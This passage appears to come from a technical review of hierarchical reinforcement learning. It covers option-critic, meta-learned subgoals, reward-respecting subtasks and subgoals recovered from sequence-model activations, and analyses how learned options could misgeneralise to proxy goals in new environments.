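The most direct method uses no separate subgoals. In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) trained every part of a hierarchical agent on the task return alone. The designer chooses only the number of options. The agent learns each option's policy and termination function along with the policy over options, and any option can start in any state.

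The rule that changes what an option does makes it more likely to repeat an action in a given state if that action led to a higher return than the option's average from that state. The return includes all later reward, even reward earned under other options. Bacon and Precup (2018) wanted this because, as they explain in *Constructing Temporal Abstractions Autonomously in Reinforcement Learning*, options that are each optimal for their own subgoal can still add up to a poor agent.

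A second rule changes when an option stops. Let $Q(s,o)$ be the expected return if the agent carries on with option $o$ from state $s$, and let $V(s)$ be the expected return if it chooses afresh. If $\vartheta$ stands for the parameters of the termination function $\beta_o$, and $\alpha$ for the size of each update, the rule is

$$\vartheta \leftarrow \vartheta - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \beta_o(s)}{\partial \vartheta}\,\big[Q(s,o) - V(s)\big].$$

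Suppose continuing the option has a value of 0.80 and choosing again has a value of 0.85. The bracketed term is then −0.05, so the update makes the option more likely to stop.

In a grid of four rooms, the learned options ended mostly near doorways, although nobody had marked doorways as important. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, an agent with two options used one to rise for oxygen and the other to dive. With eight options, the method beat DQN, an agent without options, in three of four Atari games.

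Bacon and colleagues also moved the goal in the four-room grid after 1,000 episodes, and their agent recovered faster than two flat agents. All the agents kept learning after the move, so the experiment measures how quickly they relearned. It doesn't show what a trained agent would do if it had stopped learning before the goal moved.

### How the options collapse

These rules do not reward an option for lasting longer. In theory, an agent can solve any of these tasks optimally with single actions, so options do not raise the best achievable return. Bacon and Precup report that options tend to get shorter as the agent becomes more proficient.

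The termination rule encourages this. If $V(s)$ is the value of the best available option, no option can have a higher value, so the bracket is never positive and the update can only make stopping more likely. In the Atari experiments, Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the bracket. An option with a value of 0.845 when the best has 0.85 then gets +0.005 instead of −0.005, so the update makes it less likely to stop. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) similarly uses a "deliberation cost", which sets how much better another option must be before it replaces the current one.

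Options can also collapse by growing to cover the whole task instead of shrinking to a single step. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) shows an example in which one option never stops. In both cases the agent is flat in practice, because a one-step option is a single action and an endless option is an ordinary policy.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, asked whether learned termination contributes anything. They returned to the four-room grid, with a penalty of 1 for every step, and made one version of the agent choose a new option after every step, which removes extended behaviour entirely. Going from one option to eight still cut the expected time to reach the goal from 963.2 steps to 122.5. With learned termination, the time fell from 962.5 steps to 117.4, and the difference between the two versions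 was within statistical error.

The extra options also helped by reducing the chance that every option was stuck on a bad action in the same state, from 59 per cent to 4 per cent, though they did not correct any individual option. In about 60 per cent of states, a typical option had settled on an action that no optimal policy would take. The original settings multiply each estimated advantage by 250 before it changes the policy, so one lucky early result can stop an option from trying other actions. Adding exploration worked better. In the version with a reward only at the goal, Liu and Jing made the agent act at random 10 per cent of the time in the second half of training. A single option then needed 55.4 steps on average, compared with 306.7 without the added exploration.

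These options look more like several attempts at the same task than distinct subgoals. Each learns from the same return as a flat agent, so in CoinRun each could learn to run to the right for the same reason the flat agent did. This is an inference from the training signal, not an experimental result. It is strongest for an agent whose options have collapsed, because the results from flat agents then apply almost directly.

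### Learning what to reward

Another weakness of training on the return, as Lintunen and Machado point out, is that it provides no learning signal where rewards are rare. An intrinsic reward can guide the option until the agent receives task rewards, and the task reward can still determine what that intrinsic reward should be.

*Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals* (Veeriah, Zahavy and colleagues, 2021) presents an agent whose subgoals are shaped by the task reward. The policy over options learns from the task reward, while each option learns from its own intrinsic reward. Two other networks define the subgoals by producing the intrinsic rewards and the termination probabilities. Only the policy over options receives a description of the current task, which encourages subgoals that are useful for many tasks.

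Learning takes place in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent practises on a sample of tasks and updates its options using the current intrinsic rewards. In the outer loop, the updated agent tries another sample, and the algorithm calculates how slightly different intrinsic rewards would have changed the result. Let $\eta$ be the parameters of an intrinsic reward, $\theta'$ the option's policy parameters after the inner update, and $J$ the task return on the new sample. By the chain rule,

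$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta} = \left(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta'}.$$

This is a meta-gradient, a gradient that passes through a step of learning. Suppose a higher intrinsic reward for turning left at a junction would have made the option turn left more often, and this would have raised the task return. The algorithm then increases that intrinsic reward.

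To stop the options from getting shorter, Veeriah and colleagues penalised the policy over options slightly each time a choice ended. A penalty of 0.05 worked best in their gridworld. If a goal worth 1 is 20 steps away, reaching it by single actions incurs a total penalty of 20 × 0.05 = 1, which cancels the reward (ignoring discounting). Four options of five steps each incur a total penalty of only 0.2. The discovered options lasted 5.46 steps on average.

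The gridworld had four rooms, but the training goals were concentrated in three of them. Three of the four options each led to one of those rooms, and the fourth duplicated the others. The subgoals therefore reflected where the goals were in training. In CoinRun's original levels, the outer loop would likewise not favour a reward for reaching the coin over one for reaching the wall, however many levels it sampled.

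Veeriah and colleagues tested the options on new tasks by freezing them and training a new policy over options from scratch. In first-person mazes, the new policy chose options in 63.76 per cent of its decisions, and since each option lasted about 12 steps, options controlled more than 95 per cent of the agent's behaviour. The agent learned faster than a flat agent in all four sets of mazes. This is good evidence that the options were reusable, but the new policy had used the new task's reward to learn which options to choose. An agent that kept its old policy over options might have continued to choose the options that led to reward in the earlier tasks.

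One option in these mazes explored until the goal marker came into view and then went straight to it. The goal was in the top left corner in the plotted examples, so we can't tell from the path alone whether the option was heading for the marker or the corner. By contrast, in the 2016 deep-learning system by Kulkarni and colleagues, which Bacon and colleagues compare with their own, designers describe the subgoals, so people know in advance what each option is for.

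### Why a different reward can earn more

An agent with limited time, memory or senses can get more of the task reward by training on a different reward than by training on the task reward itself. Singh, Lewis and colleagues showed this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). They scored each agent by a measure of evolutionary fitness, which serves as the task reward, and searched for the training reward that led to the highest score.

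In one experiment, the agent was a bird looking for worms at the ends of three short corridors. It could detect a worm only when standing on it. After the bird ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. The bird planned its moves with a learned model built on the false assumption that the bird's current observation contained everything relevant, so the model predicted food in places where the bird had already eaten it.

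The researchers gave the bird a reward with two parts,

$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right),$$

where $\phi_F$ is 1 just after eating and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. (These $\beta$s are weights, not termination functions.) The second part pays nothing for repeating a move immediately and nearly the full amount for a move the bird has not made for a long time.

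| Training reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

When rewarded only for eating, the bird usually got stuck and did far worse than chance. The best reward put almost seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating, which gave the bird a reason to keep checking the corridors. A bonus that sped up learning without changing the best policy could not have done this, because the plan that was best under the bird's faulty model was a bad one.

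In the other experiment, the agent had to open boxes and eat the food inside before the food escaped. In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward function included an incentive for opening boxes, so the agent learned where they were and was ready when the food appeared. Some other reward functions made the agent keep both boxes open even more often, but then it spent too little time eating.

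The task reward is among the candidates, so the best candidate scores at least as well as the task reward in the environments used for selection. It may score worse in other environments. If food had never appeared, the same incentive would have led the agent to spend its lifetime opening empty boxes. The experiments give a good reason to train on intermediate goals, but also show how such a goal can become a proxy.

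### Reward-respecting subtasks

One way to limit this risk is to keep the task reward in every option's objective. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) did this in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* for agents that plan using learned models of their options. Each model predicts how much reward an option will collect and where it will stop.

The agent describes each state by a list of features $x_1(s), x_2(s), \dots$ and estimates the state's value as a weighted sum of them:

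$$\hat v(s) = \sum_j w_j\,x_j(s).$$

The weight $w_i$ is the agent's current estimate of how much feature $i$ adds to future task reward. An option for attaining that feature maximises the expected value of

$$R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \dots + \gamma^{K-1}R_K + \gamma^{K-1} z^i(S_K),$$

where $K$ is the step at which the option stops. The $R$ terms are the ordinary task reward, so the option counts every cost along the way. The last term is the stopping value. It equals the estimated value of the final state, except that a higher bonus weight $\bar w_i$ replaces $w_i$:

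$$z^i(s) = \hat v(s) + (\bar w_i - w_i)\,x_i(s).$$

Without the bonus, the subtask would be nearly the same as the main task, and solving it would add nothing new. Sutton and colleagues define the bonus weight as one of the largest values that $w_i$ has taken over time. This is meant to prepare the agent for changes in value. A charger matters little to a robot with a full battery, but when the battery runs low, the robot benefits from already knowing how to reach one. The option stops wherever the stopping value is at least as high as the estimated value of continuing.

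Their example is a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in one room, and the goal, worth +1, is in the other. Between the start and the hallway lies a field where every step costs 1. All other steps are free, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The best route goes around the field and reaches the goal on the 18th step, so 17 factors of 0.99 discount the reward:

$$v_*(s_0) = 0.99^{17} \approx 0.843.$$

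The hallway is 12 steps from the start by this route. When the agent learned its hallway option, all its value estimates were still zero, so a bonus weight of 1 made stopping in the hallway worth exactly 1. The option's value at the start is therefore $0.99^{11} \approx 0.895$.

To see what the bonus weight does, suppose there were a shortcut that saved four steps but crossed two cells of the field. It would reach the hallway on the 8th step. With bonus weight $b$, the earlier arrival would be worth an extra

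$$b\,(0.99^{7} - 0.99^{11}) \approx 0.037\,b,$$

while the two cells would cost nearly 2. At $b = 1$, the shortcut is clearly not worth taking. At $b = 100$, the gain is about 3.7 and the option takes it, although the agent's return from start to goal would then be about −1 instead of 0.843. The actual experiment followed the same pattern:

| Bonus weight | Route to the hallway | Planning with the option |
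|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Around the field | Fastest at first, slower later |
| 1 | Around the field | Much faster than with single actions alone |
| 10 | Intermediate behaviour | Still an advantage |
| 100 | Straight through the field | Slower than with single actions alone |

How much the task reward influences the option therefore depends on the size of the bonus. With a large enough bonus weight, the option behaves almost like one that ignores the task reward and takes the shortest path.

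Even with a bonus weight of 1, the option leads an agent near the hallway in the second room back to the hallway. Only an agent closer to the goal continues to the goal. This is correct behaviour for a hallway option, but it would delay the reward if the policy over options chose the option there.

### The comparison with other options

Sutton and colleagues then tried a harder grid with four rooms, in which a move went in the intended direction only two-thirds of the time. In each test, they gave the planner the single actions and four options from one method. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options for the four hallways. Shortest-path options to the same hallways came second, followed by options from the graph Laplacian and then option-critic options.

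Planning with only single actions started more slowly than planning with the Laplacian options but ended slightly ahead of every other method. The researchers caution that this lead may not be meaningful, because they compared estimated values, some of which exceeded the highest possible value.

Option-critic came last even though it also uses the task reward. Its agent reached the goal reliably, but it learned accurate values only for the states it usually visited, and in most other states some of its options looked like random movement. An agent that followed such an option from an unfamiliar state would probably suffer a capability failure rather than pursue a proxy goal. Reward-respecting options were learned from random movement across the whole grid, so they worked from almost anywhere. This makes them better for planning, but it also gives them the broad competence that goal misgeneralisation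 requires. The comparison does not test for goal misgeneralisation, because the rewards and layout never changed.

### When the bonus outlives its reason

Counting the task reward protects against subgoals that are harmful to pursue, provided the reward penalises the harm. It protects less against subgoals that are merely pointless. In the keys-and-chests game of Langosco and colleagues, collecting a useless key loses no points, so a reward-respecting option for collecting keys would be penalised only by the discounting of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a detour of 20 steps reduces the value of those rewards by about 18 per cent, and a large bonus for the key could easily outweigh that loss.

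The bonus weight can also come from a coincidence. Suppose an agent in CoinRun estimates values from two features, one that equals 1 beside the coin and another that equals 1 beside the end wall. In the original levels, the two are always equal. Standing there is worth about 10 points, so any weights that satisfy

$$w_{\text{coin}} + w_{\text{wall}} = 10$$

fit the training data equally well. If both start at zero, every update changes them by the same amount and each ends up at 5. The wall then has a bonus weight of about 5 without ever having been worth anything in itself.

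If the designer then moves the coin and the agent no longer learns, the wall option will probably still run to the wall. Including the task reward in its objective does not prevent this, because the reward and the proxy always favoured the same behaviour in training. The reward helps only if the option keeps learning. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, while stopping at the wall is worth only about 5, so the option should learn to take a nearby coin instead. With a bonus weight of 20, it would learn to avoid the coin.

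Continued learning would also correct the value estimates. Each time the agent reached the wall and earned nothing, $w_{\text{wall}}$ would fall. If each visit removed a tenth of its current value, the weight would drop from 5 to below 0.5 after 22 visits. Finding coins elsewhere would raise $w_{\text{coin}}$. The agent's model of the wall option would stop predicting a reward, and the planner would become less likely to choose that option.

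The bonus weight $\bar w_{\text{wall}}$ need not fall with $w_{\text{wall}}$, because it is one of the largest values the feature's weight has ever had, and the definition of the subtask has no rule for forgetting it. When $w_{\text{wall}}$ falls from 5 to 0, the stopping bonus $\bar w_{\text{wall}} - w_{\text{wall}}$ rises from 0 to 5, and the stopping value at the wall stays the same. The agent would therefore keep a working option for reaching the wall after learning that the wall is worthless. This is useful for a feature whose value returns, such as a robot's charger, but if the wall only coincided with reward, the agent keeps a skill that no longer has a purpose.

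Such a skill does little harm if the agent doesn't use it. The bonus weight determines which options the agent has, while the current weights and models determine which one it picks. The failure therefore requires outdated weights or models. Continued learning corrects these, but only if the agent still receives the task reward after deployment and sometimes reaches the coin. The agent also loses reward while it learns. All of this follows from the equations, but in the published experiments, the researchers set the bonus weights by hand and never changed the environment.

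### Sutton's OaK proposal

The researchers also supplied the features in these experiments. Bagaria and colleagues raise this as a limitation, along with making every feature a subgoal. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, has proposed OaK (from "options and knowledge"), an agent that would create its own features. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), an outline from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), describes an agent in which every component learns continually and every learned weight has its own adjustable learning rate. The agent would repeatedly construct features, set a subtask for each feature, learn an option for each subtask and a model of each option, and plan with the models.

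Sutton and colleagues suggest that the usefulness of features in learning and planning should influence which features the agent constructs. This could eventually deal with outdated bonus weights. A feature for the end wall would be useful for as long as the coin stayed there. Once the coin moved, the agent could in principle drop the feature and its subtask together. But it would also keep constructing new features, some of which could be new proxies.

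In July 2026, Sutton and Khurram Javed left the AI company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture* reports that the lab is in Toronto and that its long-term goal is a trillion-parameter agent called Oak that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts of power. The lab wants its algorithms to learn without storing or replaying data. Wayfarer learns from a buffer of stored experience, so if its environment changed, it would keep learning from the old one's data for a while. An agent without a buffer would avoid that delay, but any bonus weights it had stored would still come from the old environment.

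## Subgoals recovered from the activations of sequence models

An agent can also take its subgoals from the behaviour of other agents. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a network to predict the next actions of goal-directed agents without telling it their goals. They then found subgoals inside the network and turned them into options. The task reward does not shape these subgoals, so any bias in them comes from the agents the network learned to imitate.

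### Predicting agents with hidden goals

The simpler of the two environments is a 7 × 7 grid with four walls and eight coloured cells, whose positions change at random in every episode. A task is a list of colours to visit in order. The agent earns a reward of 1 only for completing the list, and stepping on a wrong colour ends the episode. In the second environment, a simulated four-legged "ant" does the same on a 4 × 4 grid with four colours, but it has to walk by controlling the torque on each of its eight joints.

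The researchers calculated shortest routes for the grid and trained an expert agent for the ant, then recorded the resulting behaviour. They trained a sequence model to predict each next action from the observations so far, without giving it the list of colours. The model works much like a language model, but it predicts actions instead of words.

The model has six layers for the grid and eight for the ant. At each time step it holds 256 numbers, and every layer adds its output to them. This running total is called the residual stream, written $e$, and its value after the last layer determines the predicted action.

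To predict well, the model has to infer where the demonstrator is heading. Kobayashi and colleagues tested for this with linear probes, which take weighted sums of the 256 numbers and convert them into a probability for each subgoal. On the grid, probe accuracy rose from 30 per cent to about 50 per cent roughly halfway through the layers. No probe could be right every time, because the first steps towards a red cell are often the same as those towards a green one.

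### Steering the residual stream

A probe shows that the activations contain information about the subgoal, but the model might not use it. The researchers therefore trained a controller for each subgoal, still with the help of labels. A controller is a matrix $U$ that changes the residual stream at one layer:

$$\hat e = e + Ue.$$

The later layers then process $\hat e$ as if it were the original. In a made-up example with only two numbers, let the first be 1 when the model expects the agent to go to red and the second be 1 when it expects blue. The controller

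$$U = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$, so "red" becomes "blue". It leaves $(0, 1)$ unchanged, because then $Ue$ is zero. Adding a fixed vector of $(-1, 1)$ would also turn red into blue, but it would push an activation that already meant blue to $(-1, 2)$.

With the base model frozen, switching on the real controllers in the right order solved new and longer tasks at a high rate. The controllers worked best in the middle of the network, although probes could still read the subgoal in later layers. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that the network needs several layers to turn a subgoal into a specific movement, so a change near the output comes too late.

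### Finding the controllers without labels

The main contribution is a second network, the metacontroller, which learns both the controllers and when to change them from unlabelled behaviour. At each step, its encoder proposes a code $\tilde z_t$ of eight numbers. A switching unit outputs a number $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, which decides how much of the proposal to accept:

$$z_t = \beta_t\,\tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}.$$

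If $\beta_t$ is 0, the old code remains, and if $\beta_t$ is 1, the new code replaces it. A decoder then converts $z_t$ into the controller $U_t$.

During training, the encoder receives a summary of the whole sequence, including what happens after step $t$. It needs the later steps because they reveal the agent's destination, which the first few moves rarely do. The switching unit receives only information from the past, so it can still operate when no future steps have been recorded.

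An encoder that sees the future could cheat by passing on the demonstrator's next action at every step. The training loss discourages this:

$$L = \sum_t \Big[-\ln p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_t, \Sigma_t)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0, I)\big)\Big].$$

The first term penalises poor predictions of the action $a_t$ from the observations $o$ and codes $z$. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution over codes, with mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\Sigma_t$, departs from a standard normal distribution. In effect, it penalises the encoder for sending information, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A proposal that the switching unit ignores can stay at the standard distribution and incur no penalty. The model can therefore predict a long walk to the blue cell with the smallest penalty by sending one informative code at the start and keeping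 it until the agent arrives.

After training, $\beta_t$ was close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere, and it rose to 1 when the demonstrator changed subgoals. The researchers describe this match as essentially perfect, although the loss has no term that directly rewards infrequent switching.

Freezing the base model was essential. Training both networks together usually produced a metacontroller that switched once at the start and never again, much like an option-critic agent collapsing into a single, never-ending option. Discovery also worked better with cleaner demonstrations, whereas the base model could learn from data that included some random actions.

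### Reinforcement learning on the controllers

In the last stage, which Kobayashi and colleagues call internal reinforcement learning, they replaced the encoder with a policy that sees only the past. This policy learns from the task reward which code to choose, while the base model, the decoder and the switching unit stay frozen. The arrangement resembles call-and-return execution, with a controller acting as an option, the switching unit as its termination function, and the new policy as the policy over options.

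The test tasks were longer than the training ones, with sequences of twelve colours instead of six on the grid and four instead of three for the ant, and they required new combinations. With the colours numbered from 0, the grid demonstrations always visited them in the pairs 0-1, 2-3, 4-5 and 6-7. The grid test task was 0-1-2-3-4-5-6-7-0-1-2-3, in which each pair after the first follows a pair it had never followed in training. The ant's test task was 0-1-2-3, and none of its three transitions had appeared in the training tasks.

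Sampling single actions from the pretrained model would solve such a task about once in a million attempts. The comparison included CompILE, a 2019 method that also divides unlabelled demonstrations into segments but does not use a pretrained model's activations. The results were similar in both environments:

| Method | Result within a million episodes |
|---|---|
| Internal reinforcement learning | High success rate |
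| Ordinary reinforcement learning on single actions | Did not learn the task |
| CompILE | Success close to zero |
| Metacontroller forced to switch at every step | Relatively good start, but did not learn the task |
| Metacontroller trained together with the base model | Success close to zero |

These are medians over 30 runs. For the ant, success is relative to the expert demonstrator, which completed only 70 per cent of the test tasks.

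Better exploration was only part of the advantage, since the version that switched at every step found some early successes but could not learn from them. An ant episode can last 500 steps with eight torques each, so up to 4,000 numbers might have contributed to a single reward. With one controller per colour, the policy makes four choices of eight numbers each. Kobayashi and colleagues also show mathematically that when one controller is held throughout an episode, the noise in the learning signal no longer grows with the number of steps.

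The gap is large enough to be convincing for these tasks, but the tasks suit the method unusually well because each consists of distinct subgoals that the demonstrators had already practised. The researchers also advise caution because the setting is so controlled.

### What the new tasks test

The test tasks show that the agent can combine familiar subgoals in unfamiliar orders, but they give much less evidence about what each controller is aiming at. In CoinRun, moving the coin exposed the flat agent's proxy. Here, the coloured cells changed location from the start of training, so no controller could succeed by learning a fixed location. This is a strength of the training data, but it also means that the test could not expose a proxy by separating the goal from its usual location.

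The researchers came closest to testing a controller's target when they forced a particular code on the ant. They collected codes that had been active when the ant reached a given colour, then applied them in different layouts. When they applied a "go to blue" code at step 30, when the ant might already be walking somewhere else, the ant reached the target in 36 per cent of trials, up from 23 per cent. In a similar test, they applied the code for colour 1 just after the ant had reached colour 0, a transition absent from its training. Success rose from 10 to 24 per cent.

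Both results support the view that a code still represents the same target when the situation changes. However, the ant missed the target in most trials, partly because the codes were noisy samples. Here too, the success rates don't distinguish trials in which the ant stumbled from trials in which it walked capably to the wrong colour.

### Inheriting a demonstrator's habits

There is a fairly clear way the training loss could lead a controller to learn the wrong target. The explanation below is inferred from the method, since none of the experiments tested it.

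Suppose the blue cell had always been in the north-east corner. A demonstrator going to blue and one going to the corner would then take the same actions in every recorded situation:

$$\pi_{\text{blue}}(a \mid o) = \pi_{\text{corner}}(a \mid o).$$

A controller for either target would predict the recordings equally well, so the first term of the loss would be the same. The second term would also be the same, because it depends on the encoder's codes and not on how the decoder uses them. The objective would not favour blue over the corner, so the networks' inductive bias would determine which target the controller learned. The base model learns from the same kind of recordings, so it might already have learned to target the corner before the metacontroller's training began.

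If blue then moved, the agent could choose its "blue" controller and walk competently to an empty corner. Further reinforcement learning might not help much, because it changes only the choice of code, not the decoder or the base model. The codes vary continuously, so the policy might still find one that does lead to blue. An option-critic agent that kept learning could also change the option itself.

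The published grid data contain a regularity of this sort. Colour 0 is always followed by colour 1, and the researchers count the pair as a single subgoal. A controller that visits 0 and then continues to 1 is therefore correct both in training and in the test task, which keeps every pair intact. If a new task required 0 and then 2, the same controller might take the agent to 1 and end the episode without a reward. Testing this would take little work because the environment, demonstrations and method already exist.

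A successful demonstrator also never steps on a colour out of order, because doing so ends the episode. A "go to blue" controller could therefore learn to avoid every other colour. In a new environment where those cells were harmless, the agent might take unnecessary detours, and if the cells blocked the only route, it might never reach blue. This avoidance would be more a leftover constraint than a proxy goal, but the controller would have learned it from the demonstrator in the same way.

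### From small models to language models

Kobayashi and colleagues trained small models from scratch and suggested language-model reasoning as a promising next step. Work on language models in 2026 has found several of the components separately.

There is evidence that large models have internal states that last for more than one sentence. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) recorded activations at the end of each sentence while models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters reasoned in writing. They fitted a statistical model in which the activations evolve under one of a few hidden states. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the chance of staying in the same state from one sentence to the next was 0.70 before training for reasoning and 0.82 after it, so the average stay rose from about 3.3 sentences to about 5.6.

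Despite the paper's title, the increase was not universal. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figure fell from 0.78 to 0.77. More consistently, the transitions between states became more structured. The states also seem to matter to the model's reasoning, since transplanting the recovered dynamics into base models improved their performance on hard problems. But the states correspond to stages of reasoning, which may or may not contain a subgoal, and the researchers did not train a policy to choose among the states.

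Other work steers language models with codes that change as the text proceeds. *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (2026) argues that a constant steering vector works poorly for multi-step reasoning because different phases need different directions. In *Dynamic Latent Routing*, Yu, Su and Abdullah (2026) let a model choose one of 32 codes, each a learned vector, for every four tokens (words or parts of words) and add it to the residual stream. Across 24 combinations of model and question set, this beat ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 6.6 percentage points. The codes specialised without subtask labels. In six-digit arithmetic, for example, individual codes were used for different parts of the calculation, and disabling particular codes harmed particular parts.

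These codes are less like options than Kobayashi and colleagues' controllers are. Each code lasts exactly four tokens, so the model does not learn when to end it. The model selects codes that make the training text more likely, whereas internal reinforcement learning selects controllers that help complete a task. Yu and colleagues also trained the language model together with its codes, which failed in the grid and ant experiments. The fixed length may have helped, because a code that always ends after four tokens cannot take over the whole sequence.

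*Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2026) came closest to recovering something like a hidden subgoal. The researchers looked for a code that would determine a pretrained model's strategy for a problem, such as which algorithm it used to sort a list. Standard training of the same general type as the metacontroller's left the code unused, because the language model could produce its usual answers without it. They got better results by giving more weight to tokens to which the original model assigned low probability, which tend to mark the points where it commits to a strategy. The resulting codes matched known strategies and transferred them from one problem to another.

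Altabaa and Lafferty could verify this because they chose algorithmic problems in which a program can identify the strategy from the written solution. They warn that a code can also improve predictions by capturing wording or arbitrary details instead of strategy, an ambiguity like that between the blue cell and its corner. For ordinary text, there is usually no program to check which of these a code has captured. They leave reinforcement learning over the strategies to future work, so the direct evidence for the full method, from unlabelled discovery to a policy trained on task reward, still comes from the grid and ant experiments.

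## How an option's target can change meaning in a new environment

The controllers of Kobayashi and colleagues could fail to distinguish a colour from a corner if both fit the same demonstrations. An option that an agent trains for itself can have the same problem. The agent chooses a state or feature as the subgoal during training, but what the option later pursues depends on a learned reward, a learned policy and sometimes a learned termination function. Each of these may respond to something that only happened to occur alongside the subgoal during training.

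### Errors in the reward, the policy and the termination function

Suppose an agent discovers a subgoal when it first picks up a key, and in every training level the key lies at the foot of a ladder. In a new level, the key is on a high ledge and there is nothing at the foot of the ladder.

The intrinsic reward may be wrong. The agent has no built-in test for whether it has picked up a key, so it learns one from its observations, and that test may respond to the foot of the ladder instead. A policy that goes there is doing what the agent trained it to do.

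An option's policy can also misgeneralise even if its reward is correct. The reward depends only on the key, but going to the foot of the ladder always earned it in training, so the policy still goes there in the new environment. The flat CoinRun agent failed in the same way, but here the failure occurs within an option.

In a termination error, the policy may direct the agent towards the ledge, but the option stops as the agent passes the foot of the ladder. The agent reaches neither target, which would usually look like a capability failure. The option may instead keep running after the agent has the key, because the termination function does not detect success on a ledge.

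Reward errors and policy errors look the same on screen, since in both cases the agent walks competently to an empty spot. They differ if the agent keeps learning. If the reward is correct, the agent gets nothing for going to the ladder, so its policy should improve as long as it sometimes reaches the key. Further training on a wrong reward makes the agent better at reaching the wrong place. The agent uses the reward only for training, so if learning stops before deployment, the reward has no further effect, though any harm it caused remains in the policy.

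The design determines which errors can occur separately. Wayfarer's options stop at random, so their termination cannot depend on a misleading feature. Bagaria and colleagues use one classifier for both the reward and the stopping rule. If it responded to the foot of the ladder, the option would go there and stop, and the run would count as a success. Veeriah and colleagues use separate networks for reward and termination, so the two could track different features. The closest measured precedent is the flat CoinRun agent, whose actor and critic learned different proxies from the same reward.

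It is not always clear what would count as a reward error in Wayfarer. Its features approximate eigenvectors of a graph of the states it has visited. An unvisited room is not in that graph, so the features have no correct value there, and the network's output is an extrapolation. If the agent explored the room and learned the features again, their values in the old rooms could change too. We might reach different conclusions about the option depending on whether we judged it by these new features or by a human description such as "go down ladders".

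### Wayfarer's options in unseen rooms

Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer's options in rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* that the agent had not visited. They used a copy of the agent saved 0.4 per cent of the way through training, after about 200,000 steps, when it had certainly been in only the first room. They ran two of its ten options in other rooms without further learning.

In the first room, one option moved right and went down the ladder from several starting points, and it did the same in the next room. The other option moved left, using any ropes along the way. In a later room, it again moved left from several starting points and was drawn to ropes and to a pole that looks like a rope. In the new rooms, both options also avoided skulls, which are deadly to touch.

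This shows that discovered options can stay competent in unfamiliar places, which goal misgeneralisation requires. But Lintunen and Machado call the evidence anecdotal, and they selected the two options and gave no success rates.

The second option's behaviour in the new room does not show a proxy goal. Nobody had specified what the option should do there, and the researchers did not measure whether its behaviour reduced task reward. The pole is the most suggestive detail, because the policy may be responding to any thin vertical object. But training rewarded the option for changing a learned feature, not for climbing ropes. If using the pole changed that feature in the right direction, the option did what it was trained to do, whereas continuing while the feature moved the wrong way would be a policy error.

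All ten options share one encoder. If it represents poles and ropes in the same way, every option could fail to distinguish them, although the researchers did not test this.

### Choosing which features define a subgoal

Wayfarer's features come from a network, and nobody chooses which parts of the screen they depend on. Bagaria and colleagues' agent makes this choice explicitly. It looks for moments when something new happens, identifies the parts of the image that made them new, and builds a subgoal from those parts alone.

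A network estimates the novelty of each state as roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has seen a similar state. After each bout of exploration, the agent checks whether the highest novelty was more than one standard deviation above the running average. If so, it compares the most novel state with less novel states from the same episode.

It then divides the image into candidate features, mostly objects. In the two simpler test environments, it replaces one feature at a time with its earlier appearance. Suppose the novel state scores 0.9. If restoring the missing key lowers the score to 0.3, the key matters. If restoring the old score display lowers it only to 0.85, the display does not matter, because the drop is below the threshold of 0.1.

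In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent instead estimates each feature's Shapley value, which is the feature's average contribution to the novelty across every order in which the features could be added. It keeps the features whose values are well above average.

Finally, the agent stores the novel image and builds a classifier that compares new images with it on only the chosen features. One network learns the policies for all the options, and its input includes the chosen features of the current subgoal.

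Bagaria and colleagues gave two versions of the agent the same novel states to use as subgoals in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The version that had to match the whole image scored 0, while the version that had to match only selected features scored about 1,100. The researchers think the whole-image subgoals were probably too small a target for the options to learn. With selected features, a typical classifier fired in about 71 different states. One fired whenever the player stood in a certain part of the screen, in any room.

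Keeping too many features can make an option useless in new situations. One discovered subgoal was to pick up a key while having exactly one life left. If an agent picked up the key with three lives left, the classifier would not fire.

If a subgoal keeps too few features of the state, the option can still reach it in places where doing so is no longer useful. The same part of the screen might be a ledge beside an unexplored exit in one room and empty floor in another. The option would reach it in both rooms, as its subgoal requires, but in the second room this would lead nowhere. *Building Portable Options* (Konidaris and Barto, 2006) proposed learning options from the part of an agent's sensations that is always present and keeps its meaning from one problem to the next. Screen position meets only the first condition, because its meaning can change from room to room.

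### Features that appear together

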